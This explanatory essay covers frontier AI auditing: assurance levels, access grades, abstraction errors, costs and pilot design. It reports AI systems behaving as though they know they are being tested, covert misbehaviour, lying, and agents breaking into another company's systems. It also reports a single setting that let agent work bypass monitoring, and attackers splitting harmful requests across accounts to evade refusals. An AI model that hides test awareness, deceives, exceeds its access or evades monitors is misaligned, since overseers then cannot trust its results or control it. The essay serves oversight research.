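# Making Audits of Frontier AI Companies Feasible: Tools, Pilot Projects, Costs and Standards

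## What is a frontier AI audit, and why is it hard to carry out?

In a frontier AI audit, independent experts use a leading AI company's unpublished information to check whether its statements about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a standard. The idea comes from older industries. Accountants read a firm's private books and tell investors whether the published accounts are fair, and independent laboratories test electrical goods before shops sell them. AI companies still do most of their safety testing themselves and choose which results to publish.

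"Frontier" here means general-purpose AI systems that are at most about a year behind the best available, so a system can leave the category as the technology improves. The definition comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they know the work first-hand, and some would gain from more demand for it. The audits proposed in the paper would cover deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms arising from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

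### The basic terms

Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, and that a safety committee approved the release. An *assessment* is any examination of the model or the company, however light: a professor who buys a subscription and tries the model out is making one. An *evaluation* measures something. A tester might give the model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it solves. *Verification* settles whether a specific claim is true, for instance by reading the committee's minutes to see whether it really did approve the release before the launch date. In an *audit*, an independent firm runs its own hacking exercises, reads the minutes, interviews committee members, compares what it finds with a standard, and writes a report that states its conclusion and how far a reader can rely on it. (Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of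 reliance, which they call AI Assurance Levels.)

The comparison with a standard matters because a company could otherwise pass by promising very little. An auditor could easily confirm a claim like "we thought about safety before deploying this system", but confirming it would not make anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check companies against applicable laws and good industry practice, as well as the companies' own claims.

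Even a thorough audit only produces evidence. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues more or less agree. They treat standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence of compliance as separate needs, and audits provide only the evidence.

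Evaluations also have limits. The score depends on *elicitation*, the effort a tester puts into drawing out the most a model can do. A model that fails an exercise when simply asked to do it may succeed when given tools and several attempts, so a low score can reflect a weak test. In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make the system fail, but the worst failure they find may not be the worst one there is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure we can infer much from the results beyond the specific settings of the test.

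### What auditors get to see

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on access. With *black-box* access, the auditor enters prompts and reads the outputs, as any customer does. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its reasoning traces (the text it writes on the way to an answer) and the probabilities it gave to alternative outputs. *White-box* access covers everything, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). When a model gives a false answer, an auditor with only black-box access may be unable to tell whether it reasoned its way to a lie or made an honest mistake, because both can produce the same sentence.

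In practice, the grades of access overlap. The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose combines a black-box interface with reasoning traces and output probabilities, which they class as grey-box in their own table of access grades. They put things like training data, source code, internal documents and "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack most of the usual refusals, in a separate category called "outside-the-box". Auditors want helpful-only versions because when a model refuses to answer, they learn little about what it could do if someone got past the refusal.

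Companies save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, as they train it. Apollo Research, an organisation that mainly tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine checkpoints as well as the finished product. It worries that a model could develop bad tendencies partway through training and then lose them, or learn to hide them, before release. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test that Apollo ran on checkpoints of an OpenAI model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore differ a lot, but this tendency grew during a run that included no safety training, whereas Apollo mainly worries about tendencies that disappear or become hidden.

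A *transcript* is the full record of what a model read, wrote and did in one run. Transcripts matter most after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, three investigators publishing through METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI after its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to MINT Research, they used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board the agents had used to communicate. Models read and write text in *tokens*, units that are often shorter than a word. Companies charge by the token, which makes long tests expensive unless the company waives the fee.

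### Practice at the start of 2026

Only a handful of organisations were doing serious outside testing when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025. Besides METR and Apollo, they included Transluce, a nonprofit research group that specialises in studying the internal workings of models. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Proper frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, did not yet exist, although they count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples of the lowest grade.

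Most testers had the same access as a paying customer. A few got access before launch, rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and often had only days to do the work. The deepest known arrangements, with METR, Apollo and the two government institutes, were still modest. They consisted of testing through an interface, some reasoning traces, some model versions with fewer refusals, a limited set of documents, private assurances from the company on specific points, and one staff interview.

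Testers lost part of their time to mundane problems. Companies capped the number of questions testers could send, updated the model in the middle of a test, or switched to a weaker version without telling anyone when their servers were busy. After the testers left, the companies kept changing their systems, so the published results gradually went out of date.

Outsiders also had trouble judging how good the tests were. Companies negotiated a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, covering what the evaluator could examine and publish, and regulators rarely saw the terms. Many system cards (the reports that companies issue with a new model) mentioned outside testers without naming them, and Google DeepMind typically left its testers anonymous. Some companies declined to rule out training on the evaluators' questions, and such training could make those questions less reliable in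 later tests.

Nearly all of this work examined models, mostly for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and for deception. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Companies already hired ordinary security auditors to check their conventional IT security, but checks on how well they protect their model weights were far less developed. Where published evidence was missing, Brundage and colleagues relied on their own experience. That was hard to avoid in a field where work is done under confidential contracts, but it makes parts of their account difficult to check.

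Some of this has since changed. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November, but Zvi considers the terms weaker than its chief executive had pledged (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Deadlines are still short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four and narrowed its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an independent evaluation often needs twenty business days or more.

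### Right about the part, wrong about the company

Auditors who test only models risk making what Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*, which means describing one part of a company correctly but leaving readers with the wrong idea of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe four versions of this error.

The simplest mistake is to look only at the best-behaved system, which has been called "portfolio blindness". Suppose an auditor finds that a company's public chatbot is well controlled. The same company may let its own staff use an internal tool with much broader permissions, or may have sent a customised copy of the model to a customer's data centre. The finding about the chatbot doesn't show whether the internal tool or the customised copy is well controlled.

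Configuration drift happens when the system changes after the test. For example, an auditor might test an assistant that has no web access. A month later, the company turns on web access or loosens the filter that blocks dangerous requests, perhaps only for some users. The model's weights haven't changed, but the audit no longer describes the system those users get.

Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse an outright request for help with an attack, but an attacker can split the job into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts, so that no single conversation contains anything the model would refuse. Academic researchers demonstrated this before anyone found attackers doing it. Conversely, a test of the model alone can overstate the risk, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

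Finally, a company may secure its public product well but protect its model weights poorly. The product might have logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while the servers that store the weights are easy to break into. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Brundage and colleagues insist that these errors are not rare edge cases, but they give no count, and few audits had been done from which to count them. For the first two versions, they base this claim on how AI companies operate. For the last two, they also cite real attacks and thefts. The argument seems right to me as far as it goes.

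The proposed remedy is to study the whole company, including its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how its people make decisions. Auditors need to examine the hardware because they cannot tell whether the company is running an undisclosed model unless they know how much computing power it has and how it uses that power. A company-wide audit therefore gives them much more to examine than a single model.

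### AVERI and the engineering of audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US nonprofit that works on making such audits practical. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the auditing paper and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. It aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it wants to run pilots that take auditing "from 0 to 1" and leave the growth after that to others. AVERI does not plan to become a large audit firm.

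At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a target of $13 million, which was to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). The target works out at roughly $460,000 per person per year, all costs included, so even a small institute is expensive to run. The donors include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would benefit from better information about AI risk. Some current and former employees of frontier companies, none of them executives, have also donated. AVERI refuses cash from the companies and their executives, but it accepts credits for using the companies' models, which leaves it somewhat dependent on the companies whose audits it wants to make possible. MINT Research lists the sources of these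 credits as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

Brundage calls the practical side of the work "Audit research and engineering", which covers building tools for auditors and running pilot projects with companies. "Audit engineering" is a short form, not the title of an established programme. One of the tools is BenchRisk, which rates the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply it to a company's internal tests and vouch for their quality without publishing them. AVERI's job advert *Security Research Engineer* describes more of this work. The engineer would turn the lessons of pilots into new procedures and build systems that let auditors examine a company in depth while keeping its information safe.

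### The practical obstacles

Access still depends largely on what each company allows. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and he expects the problem to get worse. But from 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them.

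Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that the lightest audits cost a few hundred thousand dollars and the deepest several million a year. The money pays for computing power and skilled labour. Avoiding abstraction errors adds to the cost because auditors have to examine more systems and re-examine them more often.

A company does not want its weights or training methods to leak, and an evaluator does not want the company to see the test questions, because the company could then train its model to pass. In August 2026, AVERI and Google tested a method of hiding each side's secrets from the other. Even if that method works, a harder problem remains, because an auditor can examine everything the company hands over and still not know what it held back.

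Results are also hard to compare. Evaluators consider different threats, score answers differently and use different definitions of a dangerous capability, so a pass in one report can mean something quite different from a pass in another. Many evaluations also rely on unpublished prompts or the judgement of particular experts, so nobody else can repeat them.

Audits also need specialised workers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are probably a few hundred working full-time worldwide, and Kahn notes that AI companies often hire away people with the right skills. Those who stay need the companies' cooperation. METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens. It takes no other payment from them, but NPR reports that METR has also disclosed that such arrangements "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI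 researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Anthropic's agreement with METR is a partial exception, since the company can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic offered those terms voluntarily, and as of October METR was the only evaluator that had them.

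## How much confidence can an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions. An auditor could therefore reach a high level while concluding that a company's safeguards are very poor. Higher levels take longer and require more private information, because the auditor checks more things directly instead of taking them on trust.

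To see how the levels differ, suppose a company says, "We released this model only after it passed our safety gate." The gate is a set of tests and approvals the company has promised to complete before any release. For example, the model might have to score below some limit on a test of hacking skill, and a committee might then have to sign off.

### AAL-1: limited assurance

An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system and usually takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions of the model through an interface, reads its reasoning traces and output probabilities, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies an organisation chart, an overview of its safety measures, some documents about decisions on that system, and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, does some red-teaming,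 and interviews key staff about who reports to whom.

To check the safety gate, the auditor would read the release policy and the sign-off, ask staff how the approval went, and run some hacking tests. This could expose a mistake, such as a sign-off dated after the launch or a model that performs much better in the auditor's tests than in the company's. But the auditor has to trust that the documents are genuine and complete, and that the company released the same model it tested. The conclusion might read: "In the documents and interviews the company gave us, we found no sign that it skipped its release gate."

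### AAL-2: moderate assurance

An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and covers the company's wider practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets grey-box access to the key systems and can remove all their safety measures. The company also provides samples of its training and testing logs, some training data, records of how it allocated its computing power, and information about past incidents. It shares its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The auditor can interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams.

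An accredited evaluation organisation leads the work and takes responsibility for all of it, though it can hire specialists in areas like biosafety. It faces stricter independence rules than at AAL-1, including cooling-off periods for people who move between the company and the auditor.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of AAL-2 and above as the most expansive called for in the literature. The AEF-1 standard covers access to systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the development process, the source code or the staff. An evaluation can therefore meet AEF-1 and still fall well short of AAL-2.

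For the safety gate, the auditor would now rerun some of the company's tests to check the reported results. The auditor would also read the release checklist, the committee's records and the log of concerns that staff raised with managers, then ask people in different departments what actually happened. A statistical "signature" of the model's outputs would help show whether the public product runs on the model that passed. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level, the auditor has reproduced the company's tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

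This kind of audit can catch sloppy work, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that the company is not actively lying. The auditor could easily miss a second model that staff use internally and that never went through the gate.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. One possible definition of a leading company, they suggest, is one that produced a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year.

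### AAL-3: high assurance

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, has white-box access to all the company's models, and can investigate any area of concern. Many subcontractors contribute. A separate oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Auditors can't depend on a single client for revenue and must keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

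Auditors also monitor the company between deeper reviews. At any level, Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse or drop to a lower grade when the company makes an important change, such as replacing a safety filter. There is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

The auditor can now check every release, including models that only staff use, against the gate records and look for signs that someone changed the pass mark after a bad result. Compute accounting, which tracks how the company used its computing power, should reveal any large undisclosed training run. The conclusion might read, "We monitored all major training runs and releases during this period, and every released model had first passed the gate." A reader still has to trust that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Tampering with the monitoring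 equipment, or collusion among several parties, might still go undetected.

### AAL-4: very high assurance

AAL-4 auditors assume that the company has plenty of money and is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" assurance and suggest it could be used, for example, to check compliance with a US-China agreement on basic AI safety standards. Governments would probably have to take part, because the auditors would need legal backing and access to national security information.

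Much of the evidence would come from hardware and cryptography. For the safety gate, the auditor would want a tamper-evident record, made at the time of the test, that identifies which model passed. They would also want to account for the company's computing power, to rule out a hidden model. The conclusion might read: "Hardware records confirm that this model passed the gate before release, even allowing for attempts to evade our checks." This conclusion could still be wrong if someone had sabotaged the chips before delivery, found an unknown flaw in the cryptography, or invented a trick the designers had not thought of.

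### Mistakes and deception

The biggest jump is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are meant to catch both.

The idea of grading confidence comes partly from accounting. In a "limited assurance" engagement, an accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports that nothing came up to suggest the accounts are wrong. A full audit gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. The accountant tests the underlying records and states that the accounts are fair. Aviation and nuclear power also use the term "reasonable assurance".

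AAL-1 takes its name from the first of these, but the comparison with financial auditing is less accurate at higher levels. A financial auditor who gives reasonable assurance is supposed to look for serious misstatements caused by fraud as well as by honest error, whereas an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An investor who read an AAL-2 report like an ordinary financial audit would trust it too much. AAL-4 has no equivalent in accounting, so Brundage and colleagues borrow from the verification of arms-control treaties.

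Deception is much harder to catch than carelessness because a dishonest company chooses what the auditor sees instead of leaving evidence in the open. Small actions, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can also have large consequences. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

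The AI model itself could also mislead an auditor. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (2026), Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed what they call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. An honest company could then pass a misleading result on to its auditor.

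### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for deeper access. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access. Nobody can try every input to a model, so these auditors had to guess which ones mattered, and they could easily miss rare failures. They also could not study the model separately from the filters around it. A company that knew the test questions could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

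Grey-box access helps with some of this. Output probabilities show how close a model came to giving a different answer, and a search program can use them to find prompts that make the model misbehave. Reasoning traces help an auditor tell whether a model cannot do a task or is only refusing, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out.

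White-box access gives auditors three main advantages. Gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output, make the search for failures much more efficient. Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes, can contain information that never appears in the text. Fine-tuning, a little extra training, can bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. Auditors can do all of this without taking the weights away, through what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run any analysis on the model but not copy it.

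Casper and colleagues classify limited access to activations as grey-box, while Apollo Research classifies it as white-box, so a reader of an AAL-2 report needs a list of what the auditor saw.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, thinks auditors do not need to look inside a system. In *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), her reply to Casper and colleagues, she argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever has to fix it should find out why. Her audits use all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people, so she does not have to guess at relevant inputs. She does not care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

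I think this works well for an algorithm that has already made thousands of decisions about patients or job applicants. It works less well for a new model that might help with a cyberattack next year, because auditors have no record of that harm to examine. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

An experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, partly supports both sides. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it got, and how large the auditor was.

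The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. More access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where a gap of 1 means that one group always gets a yes and the other never does. A larger auditor network cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10. O'Neil would expect more access to help little here, since unequal treatment is visible in the outputs.

In the second task, a simulated company cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on how well it separated honest from dishonest responses, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, seeing one of the model's internal layers (stages of its computation)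 added another 0.06, and seeing a second layer added 0.05. So access matters most when the auditor can't assume the company is honest, although even full access left the average at only about 0.69.

The third task was to spot lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer raised the auditors' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 transcripts, they scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no layer. But the auditors had learned from one type of lie. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on that type and only 0.67 on types they had not seen, and extra training data often lowered their score on the unseen types. On one of these, the scores for two of the models were close to chance.

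These were small auditors, and the models in the first two tasks were tiny, so better methods might achieve more with the same access. Still, the results suggest that a company could give auditors much of the benefit of white-box access by showing them a small part of the model. They also suggest that a lie detector that works in the laboratory may fail on the lies auditors most need to catch.

Tests are becoming less reliable as models learn to recognise them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers deleted the parts of its reasoning where it considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment requires editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box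 access does not allow.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its activations found unspoken awareness of testing 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get access to activations by default wherever someone could reasonably suspect such unspoken awareness. Apollo would benefit from that access, but the argument seems strong to me, particularly because some of the evidence comes from a company's own tests.

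Technical access also has limits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

### Which levels are possible now?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid 2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. They were forecasting when auditors could do the work, not whether companies would agree to it.

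The AAL-2 forecast was about half right. For a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). So companies can provide much of the access that AAL-2 requires. But the pilot assessed only the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies.

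Brundage and colleagues' forecast also depended on better protection for company secrets and on standard methods. AVERI and Google made some progress on protecting secrets in August, with a small model. Standard methods are further behind, and in September Krywko reported that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. California's governor had asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should set one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

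Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 looks optimistic. The closest arrangement so far is METR's at Anthropic, which began in October. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that other companies start hosting outsiders now, with the same access as staff who do similar work. But an AAL-3 auditor can investigate anything, and companies have not generally accepted that. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators who examined the Hugging Face break-in had to stick to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report.

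Auditors who spend a long time inside a company could also become less willing to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". AAL-3 would give auditors the best view of the company, but it would also keep the lead auditor close to the company for years. The oversight body and the use of several auditors should reduce this risk, but nobody has tried them yet at a frontier AI company.

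AAL-4 is much further away. Brundage and colleagues called it infeasible in January. The August test with Google ran on a single chip, and MINT Research reports that the parties could not inspect all of the code and that Google's own services helped to verify the result. An AAL-4 audit would have to cover a whole company without relying on its claims. Reaching AAL-4 by late 2027 would require very fast progress.

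### Does a high level mean that a company is safe?

A company could pass an AAL-4 audit of its safety gate even if the gate were a single easy test. Critics could reasonably say that the levels measure how hard the auditor worked, but that the public will take them to mean the AI is safe.

A grade like "AAL-3" could mislead people in the same way that credit ratings did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't like a rating could go to a more compliant agency. Many risky packages got the top rating. Scholl uses this example in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* to criticise proposals for government-licensed AI verifiers that companies could choose between, rather than the assurance levels.

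Brundage and colleagues reply that the level was never meant as a safety score. They want each report to state the level alongside the auditor's conclusions, the risks covered and anything left out. They rely on the comparison with outside standards to catch weak promises. I think this answers the objection in principle, but in practice it depends on standards that mostly don't exist yet and on readers who consider more than the level.

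A harder version of the objection is that nobody has shown that higher levels give more accurate answers. The levels specify how long auditors stay, what they see and what they do, and more of each may not improve accuracy. In the lie-detection experiment, extra access sometimes made the detectors worse at spotting new kinds of lie. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, also told NPR that widening an evaluation from a single model to a system or a group of agents adds sources of variation to the result.

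Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches and suggest ways to test them. A second auditor with the same access could repeat an audit to see whether the conclusions match, and independent teams could try to fool the monitoring tools. Matching conclusions would not prove either auditor right, since both could miss the same thing. Trying to fool the tools would be more informative, because the teams would know what they had hidden.

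## How should a pilot audit be designed?

A pilot audit is a small trial run. It should produce findings about the company and also show future auditors whether the method works, how much effort it takes and what obstacles arise. Much of this depends on what the auditor and the company agree before the work starts.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Jacob Charnock and seven colleagues published in September 2026, divides those agreements into seven questions: what the evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms they work under, what they publish, and whom they tell about a serious problem. In an *embedded assessment*, outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, but most of these questions come up in any pilot. Charnock and colleagues had only two short embedded assessments at AI companies to learn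 from, so they took many ideas from banking, nuclear power and food inspection.

### What to examine

Charnock and colleagues want every embedded assessment to cover at least three areas of a company's own use of AI. Companies increasingly give their most capable models difficult internal work, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get, and outsiders can see very little of this through a public interface.

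One area a pilot audit could examine is the monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Evaluators would check whether the monitoring system captures what the agents do, detects harmful behaviour, and alerts a person in time to stop it. They would also need to look beyond overall coverage, which can be high despite a serious gap. OpenAI reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of agent traffic, but the monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

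Evaluators would also check the limits on what agents can reach. They could tell a capable model to try to escape its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and see whether anyone notices. They could check whether an agent can get passwords or computing power its task doesn't require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no assessment that had tried this. Companies may be reluctant to allow it, because details of their defences would help an attacker.

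The last area is alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Evaluators could test checkpoints from different stages of training, check a random sample of training tasks for any that reward cheating, and ask researchers whether today's safety techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months. This area needs the most skilled evaluators, with expertise close to that of the company's senior researchers.

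A first pilot probably shouldn't attempt all three areas. METR's three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026 covered only part of the first area. But if the scope is too narrow, a company can keep its promises on paper while the important risks go unexamined. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

### How to gather the evidence

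Evaluators with direct access to a company's systems can test its safeguards instead of reading about them. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could route an agent's work around the monitoring system. METR called such flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. But live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, and the company's engineers have to supervise them. The company can label the evaluators' traffic to prevent false alarms, but the label could also reveal that a test is under way.

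Interviews and meetings reveal things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention, for example, that staff routinely ignore a certain kind of alert. Evaluators can also compare what people tell them with the official account. But staff may be less frank around outsiders, or move sensitive conversations to channels the outsiders can't see.

Internal documents can show that the company tested a safeguard only against weak attacks, or that a similar problem has happened before. Companies have a legal reason to hesitate to share them, since a court may later force an evaluator to hand over documents. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

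Charnock and colleagues recommend using all three sources so that evaluators can check them against one another. They also want any company that refuses an access request to give the evaluators a specific reason.

### How long, and when?

A fixed end date lets both sides plan staff time, but the evaluators may run out of time before they have an answer. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. A flexible assessment ends when the evaluators have finished an agreed set of tests. This gives them time to follow up on surprises, but someone has to decide when they have done enough. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest a maximum length or a rule that both sides must agree to any extension.

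Evaluators could also stay indefinitely. For example, the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Evaluators who stay can watch systems change and check that fixes last. But this takes up the time of scarce evaluators, and they may become too friendly with the staff they audit. A colleague who works elsewhere could review their findings to reduce that risk.

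If evaluators come and go, the timing of their visits also matters:

- Visits by invitation are the easiest to arrange, but a company may send invitations only when it expects good news.
- Regular visits make it easier to compare results over time, but the company can tidy up beforehand.
- Visits after a major event, such as an accident or a big jump in a model's abilities, use evaluators where they are most needed. The evaluators depend on the company to tell them about the event.
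- Unannounced visits show the company on an ordinary day, but it is hard to arrange background checks, laptops and supervision at short notice.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents, because findings soon go out of date. Until there are enough evaluators, they would accept regular visits of flexible length. They also accept that pilots may have to come first in areas nobody has assessed before. A pilot should therefore work towards continuous assessment, which few companies would agree to before a short trial had gone well.

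A pilot of any length that examines a new model should start well before the model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

### The terms of the agreement

A contract should settle access, security, independence and legal protection before the evaluators arrive. It should specify what they can see and how they can ask for more. The company might, for security, require them to use its laptops and leave their notes in the building. Such rules can make a company willing to show more, but a company that controls the notes can also interfere with the findings.

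A contract can protect evaluators' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial interests and wait before taking a job with the company. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined. A strict ban on anyone with past ties to an AI company would exclude too many of the few qualified people, so Charnock and colleagues put more weight on disclosure.

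Evaluators also need a *safe harbour*, a promise that the company won't sue them for honest work within the agreed scope. Without one, they might avoid risky tests or soften their conclusions.

A company's control over who evaluates it and whom they interview can matter as much as its control over systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's November agreements because, in many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the research team and can choose which staff they speak to. The criticism seems fair. A company has good reasons to run background checks on visitors, but if it also picks the interviewees, it can keep evaluators away from the people most likely to disagree with the official account.

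Evaluators who work for several companies also pose a confidentiality risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture from METR partly for this reason. Anthropic also requires the embedded team to keep its work from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets but makes it harder for colleagues outside the team to check its conclusions.

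### What to publish

A company and its evaluators could publish nothing, a bare statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Companies will agree most readily to the first two, but the public learns almost nothing from them, and a bare statement can make a company look safe even when the evaluators found serious problems. A summary gives the main findings without most of the evidence. Only a detailed report lets outsiders judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but it takes longer to write and is more likely to reveal secrets.

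A contract could also include an exit clause, which lets the company block the findings but not hide that the assessment happened. More companies might take part on those terms, but readers would see mostly favourable reports and couldn't tell how many unfavourable ones were missing.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. The company would publish a response saying which recommendations it will follow and when.

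Some evaluators already publish statements of this kind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. It also says that the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's own report, so readers know how light the review was.

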